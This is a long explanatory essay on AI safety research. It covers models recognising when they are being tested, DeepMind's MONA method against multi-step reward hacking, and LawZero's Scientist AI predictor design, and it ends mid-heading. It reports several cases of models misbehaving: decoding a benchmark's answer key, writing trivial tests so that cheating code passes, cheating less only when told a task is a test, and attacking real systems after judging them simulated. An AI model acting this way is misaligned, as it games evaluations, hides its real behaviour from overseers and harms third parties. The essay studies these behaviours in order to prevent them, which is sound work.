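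Two versions of Olmo, a model whose developers publish it at every stage of training, already showed the separation after pretraining. The separation grew stronger when the developers trained the models on examples of good answers, then stayed about the same. So even consequence-blind training can give a model part of the awareness that the circumvention argument requires. This is to be expected, because knowing what exam questions look like helps a system predict text.

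It is harder to tell whether a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test, partly because researchers usually have no correct answer to check against. A model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and asking it afterwards doesn't establish how it interpreted the question at the time. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between how test-like a prompt appeared in the model's internal representations and whether the model mentioned a test in its answer.

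In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add a symbol to its answer when it classified a prompt as a test. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's earlier internal states. They used linear probes, which apply a simple formula to those states, the Jacobian Lens, which translates them into words, and Activation Oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about them. Over four sets of prompts, the best version of each method had a median AUROC of 0.66 for linear probes, 0.72 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.63 for Activation Oracles. On one set, all three did little better than guessing.

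The symbol is an imperfect stand-in for awareness. The model added it to nearly all the questions in one general-knowledge exam but to only 5% of the prompts in a well-known set of harmful requests, so it mostly marked prompts that looked like exam questions. A method that detected suspicion of the user's motives might score badly on this test and still be useful. But Donnelly and colleagues had made the task easy in other ways, since the model relied on conspicuous cues, and the methods still failed.

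Figures for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, show a similar gap. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card, 6.5% of the model's turns in one set of tests showed internal signs of awareness that it didn't mention, and 0.3% showed both internal signs and an explicit mention. Someone reading only the text would have missed about 96% of the turns with clear internal signs. In another 0.8% of turns, the model mentioned a test but the internal method found no clear sign of awareness, so that method missed about 73% of the turns with an explicit mention. Each method catches cases that the other misses, and there may be more that neither catches.

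### From recognising a test to acting on it

A system that recognises it is in a test still needs information about a restriction to get round it, such as which actions a monitor checks or where the tester has blocked access, and it has to act on that information. Similarly, a shop assistant may guess that a customer is an inspector without knowing what the inspector is there to check, and may serve the customer as usual anyway. AUROC measures only how well the system recognises that it is in a test.

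Researchers have less systematic evidence about how well models know the details of their situation. OpenAI studies part of this as "metagaming", its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. It considers metagaming a prerequisite for circumventing monitoring or safeguards that rely on training, though not harmful in itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks how often metagaming appears in the model's written reasoning.

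In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers gave GPT-6 Astra hard hacking problems and left a second, tempting target in the software that ran the test. Astra never attacked that target, whereas an earlier model, Sol, did so most of the time. The critique *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded, so it may have left the target alone because it recognised the test. That is possible, but a model can reason about how its work will be graded without suspecting a trap.

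Claude Opus 4.6 provides a clearer case of a model working out the details of its situation and using them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how the model was searching the web for an obscure fact when the question's odd structure made it suspect a test. Without being told which test it was taking, it identified the benchmark, found a copy of the answer key and decoded it. In one case it checked the answer with an ordinary search before submitting it, and in another it submitted the answer directly.

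Developers usually tell agents which tools and files they may use, so agents often have to infer only what developers don't disclose, such as a hidden monitor or a planted opportunity to misbehave.

The newest models seem more likely to act on what they recognise. Anthropic now has an investigator examine a model's internal states during a large set of automated tests, and a judge then scores how much awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic had reported only modest effects. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the judge connected this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether these choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have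 made, or by how much. The 43% could therefore reflect anything from slightly more careful answers to completely different actions.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on the related model Claude Fable 5.2, using one task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

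peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. The added line may also have worked as a hint about what the user wanted, since someone who measures behaviour presumably doesn't want cheating. But Fable 5.2 cheated very little in most of peralice's other planted temptations, and it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws. That is roughly the pattern to expect if the model had learned to recognise traps without becoming much more honest. Other experiments have found weaker effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested made little difference to the answers of open models, and others in which changing a model's awareness did shift its behaviour, sometimes for the worse.

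A model can also mistake the real world for a simulation. In July 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Mythos 5 treated part of the real world as simulated, whereas the designers of virtual worlds had worried that a system would realise its world was a simulation.

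Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So the model could often judge its situation correctly when asked, yet still act on a different and more convenient belief. This makes it risky to excuse bad behaviour in a test because the model thought nothing was real, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence.

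The awareness premise now partly holds. Leading models can usually tell a typical benchmark from real use, and they have improved with almost every generation. They are less reliable when tests are realistic, and nobody has measured well how much they know about restrictions that their developers don't describe to them. A developer designing a box should assume that the model will soon know it is in one, if it doesn't already. This awareness makes it harder to test whether a model has a reason to leave the box, though it doesn't itself give the model such a reason.

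## Can short-sighted training restrain a language-model agent?

Developers can't count on keeping a capable model ignorant of the restrictions on it, so they may do better to give it no reason to get around them. In January 2025, Google DeepMind tried this on language models with a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The method is designed to work even if the agent knows how to cheat in ways its overseers can't detect. It is meant to ensure that training never rewards the agent for taking steps now that let it benefit from cheating later.

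Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers wouldn't want. A chatbot can do it in a single reply by flattering a user who then gives it a good rating. *MONA* deals with hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. These are harder to catch because an agent can use its early steps to tamper with whatever people rely on to judge the later ones.

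### Foresight from the overseer

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation sᵢ learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Under MONA it learns to maximize:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

In the ordinary objective, r is the reward for a single action, γ is the discount for each step of waiting, and E is an average over the ways the rest of the episode might go. MONA keeps the immediate reward, rᴵ, and replaces all the later ones with rᴬ, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

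A MONA agent is therefore myopic only in that its training ignores the later consequences of its actions. It can still carry out a long plan if the overseer approves of each step.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets a reward of 0.1 for writing correct tests, whether they are thorough or trivial, and then up to 1 for passing them. Its program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training (with γ at 1) credits the choice of thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the choice of trivial tests with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits either choice with 0.1, because the reward for the program is used only to train the second step.

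A theorem in *MONA* generalizes this. An agent has an incentive to control something only if its action can affect that thing, and that thing can in turn affect a reward that counts towards the action. In ordinary training, every later state of the world and every later reward meets this condition. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the present action, so the agent gains nothing in training by influencing them. It still gains by influencing its immediate situation, its immediate reward and the approval itself, for instance by misleading a human rater about how useful an action will be.

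### Ten copies of an easy test

The DeepMind researchers turned the test-writing problem into an experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. For each programming problem, the model first wrote ten tests, and a fixed copy of the same model graded them. A test scored 1 if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The grader did not check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The model then wrote its program, and its reward depended mainly on the share of its own tests the program passed. The setup represents work in which people can only partly judge an AI's performance and need its help to measure the rest.

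The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether the reward for the program also shaped how the model wrote tests.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to capitalize the first and last letters of every word in a string. The ordinary agent tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent also tried sentences, single letters and a blank space.

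By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled into repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always returned the same value.

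Judged by the tests the agents wrote for themselves, the ordinary agent did better. On separate, high-quality tests, the MONA agent did much better.

A small penalty on long programs, 0.002 per character, probably encouraged the cheating. Sorting the list takes eight more characters than returning it unchanged, so sorting added 0.016 to the penalty, and the repeated test gave both programs the same result. The penalty also made one of MONA's weaknesses less visible. In some runs, the MONA agent wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer, a single-step hack that MONA does nothing to discourage. Only the length penalty kept this from being the best strategy here.

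MONA didn't reward thorough tests either, since the grader ignored coverage. The model probably kept writing reasonable tests because it already tended to and training didn't discourage this. The researchers also had to make the problem appear artificially. Gemini could already solve problems like these, so they told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, which left room for training to improve it. Both agents tried the cheat during training, but only the ordinary one learned it. This is good evidence about what each method reinforces, but much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training goes wrong on tasks that weren't designed to bring out the problem.

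### The blocked camera

To study longer sequences, the researchers used a toy world, a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, which is meant to limit the agent to one box. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. The extra point offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts only 50, so this cheat raises the agent's score whenever there is time for it.

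The researchers set the approval by calculating how good each position would be for an agent that pushed in exactly one box. An agent that looked only one step ahead and received this approval did what they wanted. When they let it optimize over more steps, it began to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors they could find a horizon at which it performed well without cheating.

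The researchers could find a safe horizon because they knew what the cheat was. In a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe because the cheat took longer. A developer with a real task wouldn't know how many steps the shortest serious hack takes, and would have to guess a low number.

They also trained a small neural network in the same world. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from DeepMind's released data. With ordinary training, the network cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In another test, the researchers started with a network that always cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the cheat.

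### When approval depends on results

A third experiment, on loan applications, had a similar outcome. Ordinary training taught the model to use information it was supposed to ignore, but MONA didn't.

The researchers then changed the source of the approval. After the agent's first step, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the resulting score served as approval for that step. The agent soon learned to influence the frozen copy's decision, and the cheating returned even though the agent was as short-sighted as before.

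*MONA* ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. The safest is for overseers to ask whether an action would help them if they had to finish the task themselves. They can give the agent more freedom by asking how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, and the main experiments used this kind of approval. They could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice that an action sets up a cheat that raises the score, and bet on a high score. The overseers would then reward the action without knowing about the cheat. If they let the agent finish the task and base their approval on the reward it received, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

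This is close to Ngo's 2020 argument that approval could create all the incentives of a long-term reward. The DeepMind researchers prove a related result, that a one-step agent acts optimally if the approval for each action equals the future reward an optimal agent would collect after it. The agent is optimal only with respect to the reward as written, so if that reward has a loophole, the short-sighted agent will use it. A short horizon protects people only if the approval comes from an overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff from the loophole or doesn't count it as a benefit.

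MONA helps even when the overseer doesn't foresee how a cheat would pay off. Under ordinary training, an agent gets the full reward for a cheat that nobody notices. Under MONA, an overseer who doesn't see what an odd-looking step is for has no reason to approve of it, so the agent gets no credit for setting up the cheat.

### What the agent gives up

The agent also gets no credit for a brilliant step that the overseer doesn't understand. Suppose an expert is playing a long game, and the expert's usual move leads to 5 points. A sharper move would lead to 7 if the expert played on from there. A very strange move would lead to only 2 if the expert played on, but 20 if an unheard-of sequence of moves followed it. If the overseer approves of each move according to how well the expert would do from there, the agent will choose the sharper one. *MONA* proves that such an agent earns at least as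 much as the expert, and here it earns more. But it passes over the strange move, which ordinary training might eventually find.

The usual example of a strange move is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and saw only afterwards how good it was. The DeepMind researchers think it would have been difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to learn that move. So they largely accept Ngo's point that short-sighted training would have held AlphaGo back, but they think the tradeoff can be worthwhile elsewhere. In Go, winning is exactly what people want, so a strange strategy that wins is a good one. When the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, a strange strategy with a high score could be a discovery or a cheat, and people may be unable to tell which.

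This also partly answers the dispute between Hubinger and Yudkowsky over whether a short-sighted system could do far-sighted work. It can, at least in small tasks, if an overseer supplies the foresight. The overseer doesn't need to be able to invent the plan, because recognizing a good step is often easier than thinking of one, and the agent can explain its reasons before the overseer decides. The agent can also work faster and on a larger scale than any person. But the overseer's judgement still limits which plans the agent can learn, and the tasks in the experiments are all far simpler than the nanosystem Yudkowsky had in mind.

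In the comments on DeepMind's post about *MONA*, one reader asked how the method would train an agent to use a computer, worrying that the agent would learn actions that looked good to its judges but achieved little. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then see that the agent was on the wrong page and approve going back. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient, but not useless. He also suggested letting the overseer see each action's immediate result, which seemed safe to him and would prevent many silly mistakes.

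Under MONA, a person or model still has to judge every step. An agent that takes 200 turns to repair a program needs one run of the test suite under ordinary training, but as many as 200 judgements under MONA. Larger steps would reduce that number, but each would be harder to judge and would give the agent more opportunity to do damage. The researchers advise making each step small enough that people can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. They admit that this could severely constrain a strongly superhuman system.

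MONA's creators didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025. They thought reward hacking was still fairly easy to detect and correct, so developers would do better to increase monitoring. But they warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training, because the agent may learn to hide its reward hacking instead of stopping. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

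### Follow-up work

Little further work on MONA has appeared, and no developer seems to have announced using it to train a product. In the original camera experiment, approval came from a perfect calculation that no real overseer could provide. To make the experiment more realistic, Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the cheat. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

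The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The runs were short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most versions only once. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to cheat. For now there is good evidence that MONA works with a perfect overseer in a toy world, but almost none about how good a learned overseer has to be.

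Single-step hacks need a different remedy. In a single response, a coding model can overwrite the function that checks its answer, and *Steering RL Training* compares several defences against this loophole. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models that learn from an AI judge's verdicts. It tests debate, in which models argue about an answer in front of the judge, and also a rule that a model must set out its answer in short numbered steps. With this rule, accuracy peaked lower and later fell faster than without it. The rule changed only the format of the answer, so this wasn't a test of MONA, but the result suggests that dividing work into small pieces doesn't automatically make it easier to judge.

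The DeepMind researchers consider single-step hacks less dangerous, since one small step gives an agent less scope for harm and is more likely to be useless than disastrous. That seems right for a click on a web page, but less obviously so for a persuasive message to the overseer, which is also a single step.

The MONA paper also states that the method offers no guarantee, even against hacks that take many steps. A series of steps that each look good might lead to a hack by accident. A model might also have goals of its own, for example from imitating people during pretraining, and choose a step that commits it to pursuing them later. Ngo had raised a similar concern about myopic training. MONA gives an agent no reward for making such a commitment, but the experiments tested for particular cheats that the tasks rewarded, and the models had no evident long-term goals for the training to restrain.

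## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in its answers?

MONA trains a model to act and tries to control what the training rewards. Bengio and colleagues would rather not train the system to act at all, and propose a new kind of oracle, a predictor whose training gives it no reason to prefer one future to another. Ordinary pretraining already comes close to this, because a model's predictions can't change the documents it learns from. But a language model with no goals of its own can still produce dangerous answers, and the new design largely responds to the ways this can happen.

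### Predicting a dangerous author

A language model that predicted text perfectly and had no preferences could still produce a dangerous plan. If someone gave it the first page of a document in which a malevolent superintelligence explains how it will take over the world, and asked for the rest, the most accurate continuation would be a plan that works, because that is what such an author would write. The model would have no more stake in the plan than in any other text it continues, but if people carried the plan out, or connected the model to software that did, the result would be much the same as if the model had wanted it to succeed.

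A real model could write only its best guess at such a plan, and in this example a user has to supply the first page. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argued that a model could also write as a dangerous author would when the user hadn't asked for one.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" treats a pretrained model as a predictor of what would turn up in its training data. A prompt is evidence that a certain text exists, and the model infers what sort of world would contain that text and what comes next. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution, which is probably what an article with that title would have said. When the prompt also included the words "ARC Technical Report", referring to the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The new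 prompt suggested a more ambitious author, but the result didn't show whether the answer was the best the model could do.

Users who want better answers have to write prompts that imply a more capable author, and eventually the most likely author is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to finding the record of an exceptionally strong chess game, whose players would probably have been exceptional people in 1990 but almost certainly machines by 2022. GPT-3.5 ended an essay on the future of AI by stating that an AI writer had written it, though OpenAI had trained this version to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to say so. If a model predicts that it is the author, anything it writes next is a correct prediction.

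Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model assigns a 1-in-1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists in secret and would plant whatever text the model's users ask for. Suppose it also assigns a 1-in-100,000 chance that people will work out how to make advanced AI safe within a year. If a user asks for the solution published next year, the model should rate the hostile AI as about 100 times as likely as people to have written it. If the user instead asks for a result that people have a 1-in-10 chance of reaching, the chance that the hostile AI wrote it is about 1%.

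Hubinger and colleagues considered several remedies. Users could ask for text from the past, when powerful AIs were less likely to exist, or describe a world in which a nuclear war has stopped AI development but some safety researchers have survived and kept working. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, although a hidden AI might still get people to write text that served its goals. None of these remedies would let users safely ask for work beyond the abilities of any conceivable group of people. Hubinger and colleagues still thought careful prompting was the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models.

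The argument assumes that a model infers where a text came from by comparing how well different explanations fit it. A few samples from GPT-3.5 are weak evidence that real models do this. A model that mostly copies the style of its prompt would be less useful, but it would also be less likely to attribute the text to a hidden superintelligence. The worry becomes more serious as models get better at inferring a text's source.

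### Forecasts that make themselves true

During pretraining, nobody acts on the model's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this leaves open what the model will do once people do act on them. The model had no reason during training to consider its own influence, but it also saw no examples in which it had influence and should have ignored it.

One example is a model trained on old market data and news. Asked for the price of a share in a year's time, it might extend past trends. Or it might predict that its users will trade on the answer, and choose a forecast that will still be right after they do. Forecasting a fall, for instance, could make the price fall by leading users to sell.

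People can't always prevent a self-fulfilling forecast by ignoring it. A shareholder who hears that the share price will fall is better off selling, even if all the shareholders would prefer that nobody sold. A model that chose forecasts because they would come true would also favour futures that are easy to predict, such as ones in which people are dead.

A counterfactual oracle avoids the problem by predicting a world in which nobody reads its answer. Hubinger and colleagues doubted that this would be enough if there were many predictors, because another model might guess the hidden answer and people might act on that guess. They hoped for a predictor that never took its own influence into account, but they found the idea hard to define and weren't sure that realistic training would produce one.

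### Marking claims as claims

In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out a design called Scientist AI, for a predictor with no stake in its answers, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. That June, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. LawZero's non-technical overview, *by not desiring*, divides agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act. The design limits goals and the means to act, but not intelligence.

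The process starts with the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue whatever people have written, including lies, threats and pleas for survival. For a Scientist AI, developers would first mark every record as either an observation or a claim that someone made. Bengio and colleagues take an example from the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions: "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²." Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to produce this sentence in the right context. In the marked data, the record would read something like this:

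In 2025, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said: "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²."

The marked record is true, although the claim inside it is false. The record doesn't settle whether the Earth is accelerating upward, so the predictor has to estimate that separately. It should give the claim a very low probability, since the claim fits badly with almost everything else in the data. Developers would record something as a fact only if it were a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement.

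The predictor would learn from a line such as "I won't let them switch me off" that a certain character said it, and might infer that the character was afraid, but its training wouldn't reward it for speaking as that character. This is how the design deals with the risk of imitating a dangerous author. Users would ask whether a plan is likely to work or to hurt anyone, and training would give the predictor no incentive to continue the plan as its author would.

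### Estimating what is true

A language model estimates which word comes next, while a Scientist AI estimates whether a statement is true, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement after taking all the data into account:

Pₙ(statement) = P₀(statement | Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the prior, a set of starting probabilities that would favour simpler explanations, and Dₙ is the marked dataset with n records.

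A model that imitates text learns how often people say a drug works, but a Scientist AI has to use what they say as evidence of whether it does. Suppose a new drug has a 20% prior chance of lowering blood pressure, and its manufacturer says that it does. The manufacturer would say this with a probability of 90% if it were true and 60% if it were false, so the claim raises the chance only to 27%. An independent laboratory then reports the same result, which it would do with a probability of 80% if the drug worked and 5% if it didn't. This raises the chance to 86%.

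Nobody can calculate such probabilities exactly for every statement in a natural language, so a neural network has to approximate them. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes other statements that may be relevant, such as "the laboratory received money from the manufacturer". The predictor estimates how likely these are, and the system averages over several sets of them. Because the statements are in ordinary language, people can read the reasons for an answer along with the answer.

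### Training without a favoured future

The training must also be consequence-invariant, so that no predictor gains or loses by its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues state this rule mathematically. If two possible futures are indistinguishable given the past and the prior, swapping them everywhere should change nothing in the training but the labels.

One example uses a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. Publishing the predictor's forecast makes it true: if the predictor gives a 70% chance of a move up, the number moves up with a probability of 70%. The same holds for any forecast between 25% and 75%, so all such forecasts are equally accurate. A predictor trying to bring the number to 5 could forecast a 75% chance of a move up whenever the number was below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it was above, and nobody could detect this by checking its accuracy.

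Up and down are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to satisfy:

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

where Q(up | z) is the forecast when the number is z. The steering predictor forecasts 75% at both 3 and −3, which breaks the rule. But a predictor that steers towards 0 forecasts 25% at 3 and 75% at −3, which satisfies it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The rule excludes a preference between futures that mirror each other, but not a preference for one that is its own mirror image. They also apply it to the training process and not to every predictor along the way, since a half-trained network will almost certainly make lopsided mistakes.

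Forecasts that make themselves true need separate treatment, because several may be equally correct. Consider again the bank that has a 5% chance of failing but would certainly fail if a respected oracle predicted it. A published forecast q is consistent if:

q = Q(failure | people publish q)

Both 5% and 100% pass this test, and a Scientist AI should have no reason to prefer either. It only estimates what would happen after each announcement, and the software around it, called the scaffold, chooses between the consistent forecasts. The scaffold follows a rule that people have written and checked, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm, so people can inspect how the choice is made. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also suggests asking about an imaginary world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence, for instance when forecasting an election.

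### A guardrail on every answer

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it checks whether the answer is likely to do harm. Developers specify a harmful event, H. The predictor estimates p₁, the probability of H if the scaffold releases the answer, and p₀, the probability if it doesn't. The scaffold then calculates the increase in log-odds:

increase = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The scaffold withholds an answer if the increase in the chance of harm reaches a threshold, α. If an answer would raise that chance from 0.1% to 0.3%, the increase is about 1.1 on a natural log scale, so a scaffold with α set at 0.5 would withhold it. This assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true when someone asks how to treat a poisoned child.

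Small risks can also add up. If the increases accumulated, 100 answers that each added 0.1 to the log-odds of harm would raise its probability from 0.1% to about 96%, even though every answer passed the check. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the total risk over the whole period of use. They note that checking individual answers doesn't guarantee that the system stays within this limit, so developers would have to show that it does for each use.

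The same predictor supplies both the answers and the estimates of harm, so a predictor with a hidden goal could get any answer past the guardrail by understating the harm. The guardrail would therefore be a poor control for the already-built superintelligence that older oracle proposals assumed. The design depends on training that keeps the predictor from forming preferences.

### The safety bound

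How likely is the training to fail at this? Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the risk of H above the limit for the whole period of use. Their main theorem, Theorem 5.26, states that at every step of training:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose we take all the predictors that random initialization could produce before any training, and group together those with about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the theorem would allow any chance up to 100%.

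The proof takes only a few lines, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as algebra given the assumption about C. The substantive part of their argument is why they think both numbers are small.

They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a Scientist AI checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and that seriously harming 100 users would require it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so tiny because the example assumes independence. A network that had learned one wrong rule, such as that affectionate replies are harmless, might make most of the 10,000 errors together. They concede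 a version of this in their appendix, where they say that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors lay in directions where a network can change a lot without losing accuracy.

They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for its effects. Such training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if something that made them dangerous also helped them learn. This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in a system trained on outcomes, but it gives no figure for C, and accidental by-products of training are hard to rule out in advance.

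Neither number can be calculated directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. They offer a simpler result for readers who reject the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the true posterior, and in that limit the system is safe if the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail. No predictor that people can build will reach that limit.

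The theorem covers only harm from the predictor's own hidden aims. It doesn't cover people misusing an honest predictor, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, trick questions, interactions between predictors, or agents that people build around a predictor. An honest predictor may also miss a hazard if the data don't contain enough information for anyone to recognise it.

### Objections to the design

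Bengio and colleagues specify what the marking procedure must achieve but give no finished algorithm, and nobody has built one yet. In doubtful cases, the procedure would mark a sentence as a claim rather than an established fact. This is cautious, but it would make nearly everything outside science a claim. The predictor would be trained on few established facts about politics or personal relationships, and in those areas "X is true" might come to mean "most people would say X".

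Bengio and colleagues reply that training always makes the predictor consider a claim's truth as one possible explanation for why someone made it. One fact about a drug can explain what hundreds of doctors write about it, so it is a simpler explanation than hundreds of separate facts about the doctors. This seems convincing for drugs, but less so for subjects where people repeat each other's mistakes, because a shared mistake is a simple explanation too. They accept that experiments will have to test the assumption.

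An accurate predictor might still not reveal everything it has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers can reward true answers, but an answer is honest only if it matches what the system believes, and developers may have no direct access to those beliefs. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasons into words, and that training penalizes reasons that don't support the conclusion. They concede that a network might hold knowledge it can't express in words, which could escape this check. They then fall back on the safety bound, since a hidden goal would still have to cause many coordinated errors before it did serious harm.

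A safe predictor also has to be useful enough for people to choose it over a language model. Bengio and colleagues argue that marking the data loses no information, because the predictor can still do ordinary text prediction if asked how likely a document is to continue with each possible word. They haven't tested whether a Scientist AI would match a language model at the same cost. The design also rules out building on an existing language model, whose training others have already paid for, because that model would have learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues do suggest experiments that retrain an existing model on marked data, to see whether this makes it safer or more accurate.

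Another objection is that people want agents and will turn the predictor into one. Soares had said that the difference between a planner and an agent was about one line of code. A scaffold could supply that line by asking the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying it out. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built this way may be an agent even if the predictor inside it isn't. They reply that the agency would be in code that people can read, and that the predictor would check each action for harm.

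A scaffold is easier to inspect if it is a simple program than if it includes another neural network. If an ordinary language model supplies the proposals, people can read the code that connects it to the predictor but not the reasons behind the proposals. An agent that makes many proposals will also tend to find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tries 100,000 of them will get about ten through. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm good enough to withstand such pressure would arguably solve the whole problem of giving AI the right goals. They think a rougher definition is enough for their theorem, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. But an agent whose plans the guardrail checks would put the same pressure on that rougher definition.

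### LawZero's work so far

LawZero now has enough money to try. It started with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*) and has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero expects to use to train and evaluate the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates the risk of actions proposed by other companies' AI systems and blocks the most dangerous ones.

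So far, the published work on Scientist AI is mostly theory. LawZero's research page lists one experimental paper and no results from a trained Scientist AI. The experiment used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, by switching part of that activity off or adding random noise, and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. With a few examples, they could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so a model might detect this and infer that it is being trained, whatever text it is reading.

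## Does training on outcomes bring the old argument back?

LawZero wants to keep consequences out of training altogether, but the companies with the most capable models now train heavily on results, with agents that act on computers and websites. If the circumvention argument lost its force because pretraining doesn't reward a model for the effects of its outputs, training on results might restore that force.

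### Tokens that change the result

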